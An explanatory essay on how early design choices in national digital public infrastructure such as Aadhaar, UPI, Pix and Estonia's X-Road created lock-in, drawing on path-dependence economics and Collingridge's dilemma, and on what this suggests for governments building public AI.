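# Early design choices in national digital public infrastructure and their lessons for public AI

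## What digital public infrastructure and AI stacks are

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) usually means shared digital systems for identity, payments or data exchange on which public and private bodies build services. The largest such identity system is Aadhaar, India's twelve-digit number, which the government launched as a voluntary scheme to help deliver welfare. Officials then linked the number to poor families' monthly grain rations, and later schemes, including a digital health ID and a ration card valid across the country, relied on the same link (Raghunath, 2026, *Data in India's Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI)*). To remove the number, the government would now have to change all of those schemes as well as Aadhaar.

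Estonia, Brazil and several other states have built similar systems since about 2000. Each began with choices about the identifier, the law, compulsory use, consent, control and price, and those choices affected what anyone could change later. This history is now useful for public AI because governments are making similar choices about it while few people yet depend on it.

### What the term covers

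Digital public infrastructure (DPI) existed before it had that name. *Decoding the G20 Consensus on Digital Public Infrastructure* (Chaudhuri, 2023) dates the term in its current form to 2022. In 2023 India used its presidency of the G20, the forum of the world's large economies, to get a definition agreed. The group's digital ministers met in Bengaluru on 19 August 2023 and described DPI as "a set of shared digital systems that should be secure and interoperable". Interoperable means that users of different providers can deal with each other through common rules and formats, as customers of two phone companies can call each other. Under the definition, the systems can use open standards, and their purpose is to give equitable access to public or private services "at societal scale". They are governed by applicable law and by rules that promote competition and inclusion, among other aims,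 and respect human rights.

That wording relies on "should" and "can", which impose no obligations, and it doesn't require the state to own the system. The software doesn't have to be open either, since the ministers' framework allows open-source components, proprietary ones or a mixture. Chaudhuri attributes this flexibility to the negotiation. Twenty jurisdictions had to accept every sentence, many of them had to consider the interests of private firms, and as late as April 2023 the officials and experts close to the talks expected a loosely worded paragraph at best.

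Three weeks after the Bengaluru meeting, the G20 leaders adopted a shorter version in New Delhi. They called DPI "an evolving concept", added that both the public and private sectors build and use it, and put human rights, personal data and privacy in a separate paragraph on what good DPI looks like.

India pressed for the definition abroad but has none in its own statutes. Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026), in *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home*, observe that the term matters in procurement and diplomacy despite having no standing in Indian law. They cite Digi Yatra, a face-recognition scheme for airport check-in, whose chief executive said in 2025 that it hoped to secure "DPI status" so that it could expand into hotels, offices and examinations, without saying who would confer that status. They also distinguish two kinds of system called DPI in India.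 Aadhaar rests on an act of Parliament and a statutory authority. UPI, the country's instant payment system, is one of a group that not-for-profit companies run with the state's endorsement but no dedicated DPI statute.

Officials also apply the label more broadly. The Press Information Bureau's *India's Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026), a government backgrounder, covers court computerisation, a vaccination platform and a tracker for child nutrition. Chatham House's *The case for expanding digital public infrastructure* (2025) uses the term both for an approach, open and interoperable digitalisation, and for the systems it produces. Its examples are digital identification, payments and data transfers. Identity, payments and data exchange are the common core, and following one customer through them is the easiest way to see how they differ.

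### Identity, payments and data exchange

Suppose Meena, a tailor in Pune, has no bank account. To open one, she has to prove her identity to the bank. If she chooses to use Aadhaar, she gives her number and presses a finger to a scanner. The bank's system sends both to the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar and holds the fingerprints, iris scans and photograph it took when she enrolled. UIDAI compares the prints and tells the bank whether they match. With her agreement, it can also send the bank her name, address and photograph, so no photocopies are needed. Proving who a person is in this way is called authentication. The Press Information Bureau reports 27.07 billion authentications in the year to March 2025. It also reports that accounts under Jan Dhan, the government's scheme for people without a bank account, grew from 147 million in 2015 to 577 million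 in March 2026.

Meena now has an account and a phone, and wants to buy thread. She scans the shop's printed code with a payment app, types the amount and enters a secret PIN. The PIN provides authorisation, meaning her agreement to this one payment, which is different from proof of her identity. The app sends the request to her bank through UPI's central switch, which the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) operates. Her bank checks the PIN and takes the money from her account, the switch sends the shop's bank an instruction to add it to the shop's account, and both sides get a confirmation within seconds. Her app, her bank, the shop's app and the shop's bank may be four unrelated companies. According to the Press Information Bureau, 691 banks take part.

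UPI mostly carries purchases like hers. IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026) reports figures from the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, showing that UPI handled 86.7% of the country's payment transactions in the first half of 2026 but only 9.6% of their value. The average UPI payment was ₹1,297. Large transfers go through other systems.

Paying by phone with Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, is nearly the same for a shopper as paying in India. Indian banks settle their balances with each other afterwards, in batches. Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório Anual do SPI* describes how Brazil's central bank instead settles payments one at a time, moving money between special accounts that direct participants hold with it. No institution may overdraw its account, and nobody can cancel a payment once the central bank has settled it. Since 2021,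 fraud victims have had a separate procedure for blocking the money in the recipient's account and asking for it back.

Some months later Meena applies for a loan to buy a second sewing machine, and the lender wants to see her bank statements. She could print them, or the lender could request them through an Account Aggregator, a firm licensed to pass a person's financial data between institutions with their consent and without reading it. Meena sees on her phone which records the lender wants, for what purpose and for how long, and approves or refuses. If she approves, the aggregator passes the encrypted statements from her bank to the lender, and only the lender can open them. According to the Department of Financial Services' *Account Aggregator Framework*, no data moves without the customer's explicit consent and registration is voluntary. Insurers, fund managers and the network that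 handles India's goods and services tax may also supply records, but only firms under a financial regulator may receive them. Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Crosses 500 Million Consents* (2026), a press release from the industry's self-regulatory body, reports that 36.8 million loans used the framework in the year to March 2026, or 11.8% of all retail and small-business loans by number.

If Meena had needed to show a driving licence, she could have sent it from DigiLocker, a government document wallet with 676 million users. Estonia does not use a licensed go-between. Its databases exchange records through a software layer called X-Road, without being merged. When a clinic needs a patient's address, its system sends a signed and encrypted request directly to the population register, which returns that record and keeps the original.

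The India Stack is the collective name for India's identity, payments and data layers. In software, a stack is a set of layers in which each one uses those beneath it. Raghunath describes how volunteers from iSPIRT, a group of technologists, developed much of the India Stack under a pledge not to put commercial interests above the national interest. The layers depend on one another only loosely. Aadhaar helped Meena open the bank account she needs for her payment, but the PIN she types in the shop is unrelated to her fingerprint.

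### The systems, their dates and their size

| System | Country and function | Began | Who runs it | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Road | Estonia, data exchange | 2001 | Information System Authority, a state agency | National, in a country of about 1.4 million people |
| Aadhaar | India, identity | 2009 | UIDAI, a statutory authority | 1.44 billion numbers generated by March 2026 |
| UPI | India, payments | 2016 | NPCI, a company owned by banks and other payment firms | 24.72 billion payments in November 2026 |
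| Account Aggregator framework | India, data exchange | Rules 2016, live 2021 | 17 licensed firms, under the Reserve Bank of India | 284.6 million linked accounts in March 2026 |
| Pix | Brazil, payments | 2020 | Banco Central do Brasil, the central bank | 154 million users in November 2026 |

The scale figures measure different things, so they are not a sound basis for ranking the systems. The Aadhaar total, from the Press Information Bureau, counts every number ever generated, including those of people who have since died. The UPI figure is NPCI's monthly count, which IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026) reports along with a value of ₹31.13 trillion. The Account Aggregator figure, from the Department of Financial Services, counts accounts, and one person may link several. Sahamati put that number above 310 million by September. The Pix figure comes from Jornal de Brasília's *Pix faz 6 anos com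 154 mi de usuários* (2026), published on the system's sixth anniversary. Grupo Amanhã's *Pix movimentou mais de R$ 35 trilhões em 2025* gives a narrower count of 148 million people who used Pix in 2025, about seven in ten Brazilians, plus 12.8 million companies.

Only payments can be roughly compared. Brazilians made almost 80 billion Pix payments in 2025, up 25.7% on the year before, according to central bank figures in Correio do Povo's *Volume de transações via Pix cresce 25,7% em 2025, aponta BC*. That is about 220 million a day, or one per inhabitant. In India, UPI handled about 824 million payments a day in November 2026, or a little over half a payment per inhabitant.

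Some of these systems have more than one possible starting date. Aadhaar goes back to 2006, when an Indian ministry set up a project to identify families below the poverty line. Raghunath places the government's invitation to Nandan Nilekani, the technologist who first chaired UIDAI, in 2008. An order created the authority in January 2009, and it issued the first numbers in 2010. The Account Aggregator framework existed only as rules for five years before customers could use it. Pix has the clearest starting date, 16 November 2020, when the central bank launched it.

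### AI stacks, and why governments reach for the comparison

An AI stack is the set of layers needed to offer AI services. The bottom layer is computing power, which includes specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they use. The next layers are data, meaning the text, images and records that developers use to train models, and the models themselves, which turn a question into an answer. Interfaces sit above the models and let other software send a question and get the answer back. The top layer is the applications that people use. When a farmer asks a phone service in Marathi why the cotton leaves are curling, the application sends the question through an interface to a model. The model's developer trained it partly on Marathi text, and someone else may own the chips it runs on.

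There is no agreed definition of what makes an AI stack public. A workable test is whether a public body owns a layer, pays for it or sets the terms on which others may use it, and is accountable for those terms. A state can meet that test at one layer and buy everything else on the market. India's AI programme, for instance, subsidises researchers' and start-ups' use of chips that private companies own. The test is close to the G20 ministers' approach to DPI, in which private firms may build and run a system and the public element lies in access and rules. Under this test, "public AI" can describe very different things, from a government data centre to a free collection of recorded speech.

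Governments have several reasons to cite the earlier systems when they plan for AI. One is that these systems are evidence of capacity. A state that has enrolled more than a billion people, or moved most of a country's everyday payments onto a shared system, can argue that it knows how to build at that scale. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, made this argument at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He said India had built digital public infrastructure for 1.4 billion people at very low cost, and presented the same vision as the foundation of the country's AI programme.

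The division of labour is also attractive. In payments, the state or a body it endorses provides the shared layer, and private companies compete on top of it. Raghunath cites a 2023 book by Rahul Matthan that presents this as a "third way" between laissez-faire and socialism. In AI, the same arrangement would mean private applications built on public computing power, data or models, so a government would not have to build everything itself or leave everything to the market.

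Dependence on foreign suppliers is another worry, and probably the one that applies most widely across countries. The argument for EuroStack, a proposed European set of digital layers that includes chips, cloud computing and AI, starts from the estimate that Europe imports 80% of its digital services. It reflects a fear of lock-in, where leaving a chosen system costs more than most users can bear alone. India has DPI to offer other countries. By February 2026 it had signed DPI agreements with 24 of them, and the Press Information Bureau counts more than 25 countries that are adopting or exploring MOSIP, an open-source identity platform developed in India.

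The comparison between DPI and AI is recent. In their 2023 New Delhi declaration, the G20 leaders discussed DPI and AI in separate parts and did not propose either as a pattern for the other.

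## What lock-in means and how to tell whether a choice was reversed

Europe's worry about imported digital services and India's reliance on the Aadhaar number in its ration schemes both began with an early choice that other people built on. Economists call such a process path-dependent. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) defines it as a sequence of changes whose outcome can depend heavily on remote events, including accidents. Such a process can settle into lock-in, in which most users would lose by switching on their own, even where a better system exists. Switching may still benefit them if everybody does it together.

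### How an accident becomes a standard

David's example was the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. The metal bars carrying the letters jammed when struck in quick succession, so he rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jamming. Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the QWERTY layout. The layout had no commanding lead for years. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were soon selling typewriters that had no bars to jam and put the most useful letters in the middle row.

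Then touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers taught it on Remington's keyboard. Offices now had a reason to buy the machine that trained typists knew, and typists had a reason to learn the layout that most offices owned. Each new user strengthened both reasons. Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, but manufacturers could rearrange the keys at little cost, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY. David's general point is that the side that can change easily adapts to the side that can't. In a payment system, banks can rewrite their software, but it would be expensive to retrain several hundred million people who have learned one way to pay.

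The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out the general mechanism in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He imagines an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and nobody cares which side of the road to use. Once one side gets ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, the remaining drivers join it. After that, small rewards to individual drivers for changing sides would achieve nothing.

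Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, shows that the worse technology can win. Puffert's survey of the debate, *Path Dependence*, reprints his numbers. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter, and technology B is worth 4. Every ten adoptions of A add 1 to its value, and every ten adoptions of B add 3 to its value. After thirty adoptions, either would be worth 13, and after ninety, B would be worth 31 and A only 19. But the first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. Arthur assumes that adopters consider only the immediate benefit to themselves and that no company owns either technology.

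### A worked example of switching

Those models describe people choosing for the first time. Governments more often face people who already use something, and a small example shows why they don't switch.

Suppose 1,000 traders in a town use a payment app that can pay only other users of the same app. To each trader the app is worth *v* times the share of the others who use it. A new app is better by *d*, and joining it costs *c* in time and trouble. If a share *x* of the traders has already moved, a trader who stays gets *v*(1 − *x*), and one who moves gets *vx* + *d* − *c*. Moving is worthwhile only if the second amount is larger, which means that

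*x* > (*v* + *c* − *d*) / 2*v*.

Let *v* be 10, *c* be 2 and *d* be 4. The threshold is then 8/20, or 40%.

| Share already moved | Value of staying | Value of moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 2 |
| 20% | 8 | 4 |
| 40% | 6 | 6 |
| 60% | 4 | 8 |
| 100% | 0 | 12 |

The first trader to move would fall from 10 to 2, so nobody goes first. But if all 1,000 moved, each would rise to 12. The traders are locked in, even though they all know the new app is better and would gladly switch if the others did.

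Suppose the two apps interoperate. Each trader can then reach everybody from either app, so the share that has moved no longer affects the choice. Staying is worth 10 and moving is worth 12, and each trader moves at once because *d* exceeds *c*. Interoperability doesn't make every switch worthwhile, though. If joining cost 5 instead of 2, the traders would do better to stay, even if they could coordinate a move.

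The example leaves out a good deal. Real traders care more about their own customers than about the town as a whole, so a cluster of people who mostly deal with each other can move long before 40% of the town has. It also ignores the work that interoperability takes, since somebody has to write the common rules and make the older app comply with them.

### The objection that few such errors are remediable

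Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two American economists, think that harmful lock-in is much rarer than these models suggest. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they criticize writers on the subject for treating different claims as one. An early choice may persist and do no harm, like a lifelong habit of parting one's hair on the left. It may also turn out badly when nobody could have known better at the time. They count lock-in as a market failure only if people failed to adopt a better option that was known and worth its full cost, including the cost of getting everyone to switch. They call this kind of error "remediable".

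They expect such errors to be rare because each one is an opportunity for profit. The owner of the better technology can subsidise early adopters and recover the money later. In the town above, a company behind the new app could pay the first trader a little over 8 to move, slightly less to each one after that, and nothing once 40% had moved. The payments would total about 1,600, or 1.6 for each of the 1,000 traders. Each trader gains 2 from the move, so the company could charge the money back and leave everyone better off. The result depends on the numbers, however. If reaching the others were worth 20 to each trader instead of 10, the payments would total about 4,050, roughly twice what the traders gain from the move.

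The QWERTY keyboard now looks like a weak example of a remediable error. David relied on US Navy experiments in which typists retrained on the rival Dvorak keyboard recovered the cost of their training within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, found that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak supervised the Navy study, and they call it rigged. In the studies they prefer, the Dvorak layout's advantage was between 2% and 6%. Puffert cites a higher estimate of about 10% but accepts that switching would cost more than it was worth. He also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how QWERTY originally won.

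David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, calls their classification of limited use to historians and misleading as a guide to policy. Puffert's own reply is that the interesting cases usually involve people who could not foresee the consequences, and that an unforeseeable loss can still be large.

Puffert's strongest case is the British coal wagon. Until the middle of the twentieth century, British railways moved coal in small, old wagons mostly owned by the collieries. Puffert reports the historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger wagons under railway control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% a year. The small wagons survived until the state nationalised the railways and the coal industry after the Second World War. Another historian, Van Vleck, has defended them as a convenient way to deliver small loads,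 though Scott found that few coal users benefited. It is still unclear whether the error was remediable in the strict sense, because Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the ownership sooner.

Liebowitz and Margolis's argument relies on voluntary exchange and on somebody being able to profit from a better solution. They concede that where a state can compel people, the usual presumption of efficiency fails and poor arrangements may last a long time. No entrepreneur can offer Indians a rival national identity number and subsidise its first users, so the market won't correct a bad choice there. It is still fair to apply their test to critics of such systems, by asking them to name a feasible alternative and include the cost of switching to it.

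### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) also addresses whether anyone could have known better at the time. His dilemma is that "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012), but by the time a technology's effects are known, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could predict the air pollution. Now everybody can measure the pollution, but whole cities depend on the car.

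Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, because he did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists the warning signs he found in projects such as nuclear power and large irrigation schemes: long lead times, big units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. When the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown, he recommended the option with low fixed costs, so that people lose less money if it fails.

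Croy objects that this advice requires knowledge that Collingridge says planners lack. Flexibility costs money, and planners who can't foresee the mistakes can't tell how much flexibility to buy. Croy would include some easily corrected options among those under development without requiring every project to be easy to correct, which seems right and is also cheaper.

The dilemma is less severe in practice than in theory. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that governments often did control new technologies. They managed it best when the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with a new engine that emits a known pollutant. This suggests asking whether the risks of an identity or payment system were really unforeseeable, or whether something similar had already gone wrong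 elsewhere. If the builders went ahead despite specific warnings, ignorance is a poor excuse for the result.

### Four kinds of lock-in

People can be stuck with a system for different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

Rules create lock-in when a law, licence or contract holds people to the old system until a legislature, regulator or court releases them. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) observes that agreement on rules is hard to reach and that institutions tend to prefer stability, so rules often stay in force after the evidence for them has weakened. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, adds that shared experience lets people predict one another's behaviour without a central planner. Someone who abandons a shared convention alone loses that benefit.

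Technological lock-in comes from parts that fit only each other. A railway almost never replaces all its track and trains at once, so new wagons have to fit the old track and new track has to fit the old wagons. The gauge, or distance between the rails, therefore stays the same even after all the original equipment has been replaced. Puffert cites an estimate of $5 billion for converting Spain's railways to the gauge used in France, a cost that had ruled out the change.

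Lock-in in markets kept the 1,000 traders on the old app. Each trader stayed only because the others were there, as no law or technical obstacle prevented them from leaving.

Data already collected creates a different problem, because reversing the collection is often impossible rather than expensive. A government can close an identity scheme and still hold everyone's fingerprints, as may anyone who copied them, and citizens can't change their fingerprints.

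To classify a case, it helps to imagine one obstacle gone and ask whether people could then leave. Some cases remain difficult:

- **Rules or technology.** Britain's coal wagons suited the sidings and loading equipment around them, which looks like technology. But regulation also obliged railways to carry the collieries' wagons at set rates or pay compensation. Replacement followed soon after ownership changed, so the rules were probably the tighter constraint. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argues that in fossil fuels the two grew up together, in which case removing either one alone may free nobody.
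- **Technology or markets.** By the mid-1890s a manufacturer could fit any keyboard to a typewriter. In the 1980s Apple sold a computer with a switch that changed the layout instantly. With the mechanical obstacle gone, most people still used QWERTY, because they had learned it and expected to find it on every other machine. That is mainly lock-in in markets.
- **Markets or rules.** NPCI set a limit on the share of UPI payments any one app may handle and then repeatedly postponed it. Users' habits produced the concentration, but a regulator's decision could reduce it.
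- **Data or technology.** Suppose an identity agency keeps only the numerical summaries that one supplier's software makes from fingerprints. A new supplier can't read them, and the agency must call everyone back. Had it kept the original images, it could convert them, and the problem would be one of technology. Keeping the images makes a later theft worse, so a choice that helps the agency leave its supplier can do more lasting harm to the people in the database.
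- **Data or rules.** A court orders companies to delete the identity numbers they hold. The rule has changed that day. Copies in forgotten backups, or in the hands of someone who bought them, have not.
- **Data or markets.** A lender with ten years of a customer's repayment records can judge her more accurately than a newcomer can. If she can send those records to a rival, she is free to leave, so this part of the problem lay in the market. The old lender still has its copy.

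### The hourglass argument

Interoperability freed the traders in the example, and supporters of DPI have made it a design principle. *Digital Public Infrastructure*, a background paper by Sankritik and Shetty for the World Bank's 2025 *World Development Report*, describes successful systems as an hourglass, with many applications at the top, many kinds of technology at the bottom, and a small set of common standards connecting them at the narrow waist. It places Aadhaar, UPI and Pix in this pattern.

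Part of the argument is that a common standard reduces the number of connections needed. If 50 payment apps had to connect separately to 700 banks, they would need 35,000 links. With one common format, each app and each bank connects once, for a total of 750 links. A bank can then change its software, or a customer can change apps, without anyone else having to do anything. A government that keeps the standards few and simple can therefore correct mistakes in nearly everything else by replacing the parts that don't work.

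The waist is the one part of the system that nobody can replace alone, because all 750 participants depend on it. Sankritik and Shetty themselves write that governments, in choosing the standards, effectively choose who can take part in the digital economy. In a 2024 essay for the Center for the Advanced Study of India (CASI) at the University of Pennsylvania, the lawyer Smriti Parsheera goes further and asks whether systems that create competition among their users may become monopolies themselves. She cites an Indian government advisory group, led by Nandan Nilekani, which in 2011 described the operators of such systems as natural monopolies because of their high initial costs, economies of scale and network effects. The group proposed having several operators that interoperate. In payments, the Reserve Bank's plan for a competitor to NPCI had failed to produce one when Parsheera wrote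 her essay.

Both arguments can be correct about the same system. UPI lets customers switch apps but gives the country no alternative to its central operator. If the waist is only a set of published rules, several organisations can run it, and one can fail without stopping the rest. Estonia's databases, which send records directly to one another through X-Road, are closer to that design than UPI, where one company's switch handles every request between banks. If there were two central switches that did not interoperate, the 40% threshold from the example would apply again, this time to whole banks.

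### Telling whether a choice was reversed

A reversal is a change that undoes an early choice in practice, so an announcement or amended law is not enough. If a ministry declares an identity number optional for school admission but the enrolment software still rejects forms without one, parents still have to provide it. Evidence of a reversal must show that schools admit children without the number and that clerks no longer ask for it.

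There are four things to find out about any early design choice: whether anyone tried to reverse it, who had the power to do so, how much money and effort that took, and what could not be undone.

If nobody tried to reverse a choice, the reason needs investigating. People may have been content, which is the harmless kind of persistence that Liebowitz and Margolis describe, or they may have thought an attempt was hopeless. Heavy use doesn't show which. Genus and Stirling recount what Collingridge called the hedging circle, in which electricity planners build for high forecasts of demand, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecasts come true. A government that makes a system compulsory can likewise produce its own evidence of demand. Complaints, court cases and rejected proposals are better evidence, because they show that somebody wanted a change.

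The people who want to reverse a choice often depend on others to do it. Neither typists nor offices could have changed the keyboard standard alone, and no railway company could take the coal wagons away from the collieries. A court may be able to strike down a rule but not to rewrite the software that enforces it.

Reversing a choice involves paying to run the old and new systems side by side for a time. It also causes trouble that isn't included in any budget, such as when a pensioner has to enrol again. A failed attempt can also cost money and cause trouble, which may explain why nobody tried again.

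Data is usually the part that cannot be undone, but the years spent under the original choice are lost too. Britain replaced its coal wagons after nationalisation but could not recover the decades of higher operating costs. Withdrawing a fingerprint scanner does not make up for the grain a family went without because the scanner failed to read a fingerprint.

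## One permanent identity number for everything

According to Banerjee (2026), in *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look*, Indian officials chose between 2009 and 2016 to give each resident one permanent number, tied to fingerprints that nobody can change, and to use it as a common key in banking, telecoms, tax and welfare. Anyone who holds two databases that contain this key can match the records about the same person. If Meena's bank, phone company, tax office and ration shop all store the same twelve-digit number, their records are easy to join. If each used a different number, somebody would have to match names and addresses, which is harder because many people share a name.

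India chose both to use the same identity number everywhere and to let people prove the number was theirs with biometrics instead of a card or password. Austria and Estonia show that a country can make these two choices separately.

### How a person gets and uses a number

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's 2021 audit, *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*, describes how residents enrol for a number. A resident brings papers to an enrolment centre or, if she has none, an introducer who already has a number and vouches for her. The operator types in her name, date of birth, gender and address, and records ten fingerprints, two iris scans and a photograph. After four failed attempts to get good prints, the operator may force the software to accept bad ones. Koner, Naik and colleagues, most of whom work at the Authority, explain in *Towards Billion-scale Multi-modal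 Biometric Search* (2026) that this is allowed because the law entitles every resident to a number, and many of the people who most need one are labourers with worn or cut fingers.

The centre's software encrypts the record and sends it to UIDAI's central repository. Software there looks for an existing entry with the same personal details, then compares the applicant's fingerprints, irises and, nowadays, face with those of everyone already enrolled. UIDAI runs matching software from three companies. When one company's system reports a duplicate, a second company's system checks it, and staff can review the case before UIDAI refuses anyone. If the applicant is new, UIDAI generates a random twelve-digit number and posts it to her. She keeps the number for life, and UIDAI never gives it to anyone else.

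Children under five are exempt from the fingerprint check. UIDAI links each child's number to a parent's and asks for the child's prints at five and again at fifteen. By March 2019 it had issued about 115 million numbers this way.

Authentication is a much easier task. When Meena pressed her finger to the bank's scanner, UIDAI compared her fingerprint only with the record under her number. UIDAI can reply with just a yes or no, or also send her details, a service called e-KYC ("know your customer"). She could instead have typed in a code sent to her phone.

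Software that wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of fingerprints from different people is accurate enough to check a person against their own record. In a search through 1.4 billion people, it would produce about 140,000 wrong matches for each newcomer, so enrolment collects all ten fingerprints and scans of both irises.

### The arithmetic of duplicate checking

Each new person must be compared with everyone already enrolled, so enrolling *N* people takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 comparisons, or about *N*²/2. For 1.4 billion people that is 9.8 × 10¹⁷, close to a billion billion. If a million people enrol on a day when the database already holds 700 million, the software must make 700 trillion comparisons, which matches the daily figure in Biometric Update's *Indian government conducts ongoing analysis of biometric identity database*.

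If the software wrongly matched two different people once in a trillion comparisons, an illustrative rate, it would still produce 9.8 × 10¹⁷ × 10⁻¹² = 980,000 false matches. In each case, it would wrongly report a person as already enrolled. Doubling the population would quadruple the number of false matches.

UIDAI's own early test gives a worse rate. Srikanth Nadhamuni, then the authority's head of technology, reported that 0.057% of new people wrongly matched somebody in a database of 84 million. Dividing 0.057% by 84 million gives about seven false matches per trillion comparisons. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, derived almost the same rate from the test. For 1.4 billion people, this rate implies about 6.7 million false matches, and the last person to enrol would have a one in a hundred chance of wrongly matching somebody.

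UIDAI's *Erring on Aadhaar* (2016), a reply to a similar analysis by Hans Verghese Mathews, accused him of serious mathematical errors and called the problem non-existent. A false match need not deny anyone a number, since a second system and then a person can overrule the first, but the problem did exist. According to the audit, by March 2019 UIDAI had issued 8.9 million numbers after manual checks, in cases that the software had rejected. At the rate from the early test, there would have been about 4.3 million false matches among the 1.12 billion people UIDAI had checked by then. Worn fingers probably explain part of the difference, because the formula assumes that every pair of people is equally easy to tell apart.

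The software can also miss a real duplicate, so that one person gets two numbers. A stricter threshold for declaring a match reduces false matches but lets more duplicates through. UIDAI (2012) put missed duplicates at 0.035%, but Nadhamuni noted in slides that the duplicates in the test seemed to have better images than the general population.

Officials knew they were trying something new. The Ministry of Planning later told Parliament that UIDAI's own biometrics committee had written in December 2009 that nobody in the world had ever checked for duplicates on this scale. The committee was warning of uncertainty rather than predicting failure, and UIDAI ran a pilot study before going ahead. Still, Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to correct in such cases.

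### What the auditor found

UIDAI had cancelled about 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019, less than 0.04% of all those issued, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India. This total includes only the duplicates that UIDAI found. At the Bengaluru regional office, residents reported 5,388 cases of multiple numbers over five years, 860 of them in 2018–19, by which time UIDAI said it had an automatic process for finding duplicates. The office also had cases in which different people held numbers with the same biometrics. UIDAI could not give the auditors figures for its other regions.

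UIDAI said that its duplicate check was 99.9% accurate. Nobody can confirm this without knowing how many people tried to enrol twice, and Banerjee points out that no outside body has had access to the live database to test it.

The auditors criticised the contracts more strongly. UIDAI's main contractor regularly missed its accuracy targets for authentication, and the authority's technical centre recommended penalties of ₹132.9 million, but UIDAI collected none of it. The contract capped penalties at 20% of the quarterly fee, which excluded payments for the biometric software, and penalties for other failures had already reached the cap. UIDAI has since signed contracts directly with three suppliers, and these include penalties for missing accuracy targets.

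Poor enrolment data also caused problems for people later. In 2018–19, residents updated their biometrics 30.4 million times and had to pay for the 73% of updates that were voluntary. The auditors took this as a sign that many original prints were not good enough, and objected to charging people to update them. UIDAI replied that fingerprint authentication succeeded in 74–76% of transactions in 2019–20, up from 70–72% three years earlier, but showed no basis for the figures. It also admitted it had not analysed why attempts failed, though a family can lose its rations when a scan fails.

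### A new matching system

UIDAI is now replacing its matching software. *The Invisible Shield* (2026), a February press release from the Ministry of Electronics & IT, announced a system for fingerprints, faces and irises that UIDAI had developed with a research institute in Hyderabad. UIDAI had used it to rerun the duplicate check for several states and expected to cover the whole country "in the coming months".

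Koner and his colleagues give a more cautious account in May. They tested the system on 20 million records, where it wrongly matched 35 of 34,812 new people and missed 18 of 37,835 known duplicates. That was as good as or better than the three commercial systems that Aadhaar uses. With false matches held at 0.1% of new people, the share of duplicates missed rose with database size, from 0.28% at 20 million records to 1.2% at 100 million and 4% at 220 million. (The 0.28% is hard to reconcile with the 18 misses above, which come to 0.05%, but the trend is clear.) Allowing 0.5% false matches cut the misses at 220 million records to 0.3%.

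The full database has 1.55 billion records, partly because UIDAI keeps the records of people who have died. If false matches grow in proportion to the database, that same setting would send about 3.5% of newcomers to a second check. Koner and colleagues write that scaling up to the full database is under way and will need "significant innovations" in the models and engineering.

Although this work is unfinished, it gives UIDAI a way out of one kind of lock-in. UIDAI can leave its suppliers because it can make new numerical summaries from the data it collected at enrolment, without calling anyone back. It already uses the new fingerprint software alongside a supplier's for authentication, and Koner and colleagues report that the combination roughly halved failures.

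### How Austria and Estonia divided the problem

Austria gives each resident a different identifier in each area of government, such as tax or health, instead of one common number. Under its E-Government Act of 2004, a central authority encrypts the resident's entry number in the population register to make a secret source number. It then combines the source number with a code for the area and runs the result through a one-way function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Neither the tax office nor the health authority can work out the other's identifier for the same person. If a law lets them exchange a record, the central authority supplies the other office's identifier in a form that only that office can read. Officials could still match people by name and date of birth, so the design makes linking records harder to do and easier to police but does not rule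 it out.

Estonia took nearly the opposite approach. It gives everyone one personal code and uses it almost everywhere, so the code is a common identifier. But people prove their identity with an identity card, not with the code or a fingerprint. ICLE's *The Governance of Digital Public Infrastructure* describes the card as carrying certificates and using public-key encryption. Its chip holds a secret key that never leaves it. When an Estonian logs in to a service and enters a PIN, the chip signs a message with the secret key, and the service checks the signature with a matching public key.

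In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a widely used chip made weak keys, so an attacker with enough computing power could work out the secret key from the public one. About 750,000 Estonian cards had the flaw. The government suspended their certificates that November, and cardholders got new keys, made by a different method, online or at a service office. Most kept the same physical card, and everyone kept the same name and personal code.

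| Country | Same number across services? | Proof of identity | After a theft or flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Fingerprint, iris, face or phone code | Lock the biometric; the body stays the same |
| Austria | No, one per area of government | Electronic ID | Issue new credentials |
| Estonia | Yes | Secret key on a card or phone | Issue new keys, cancel the old ones |

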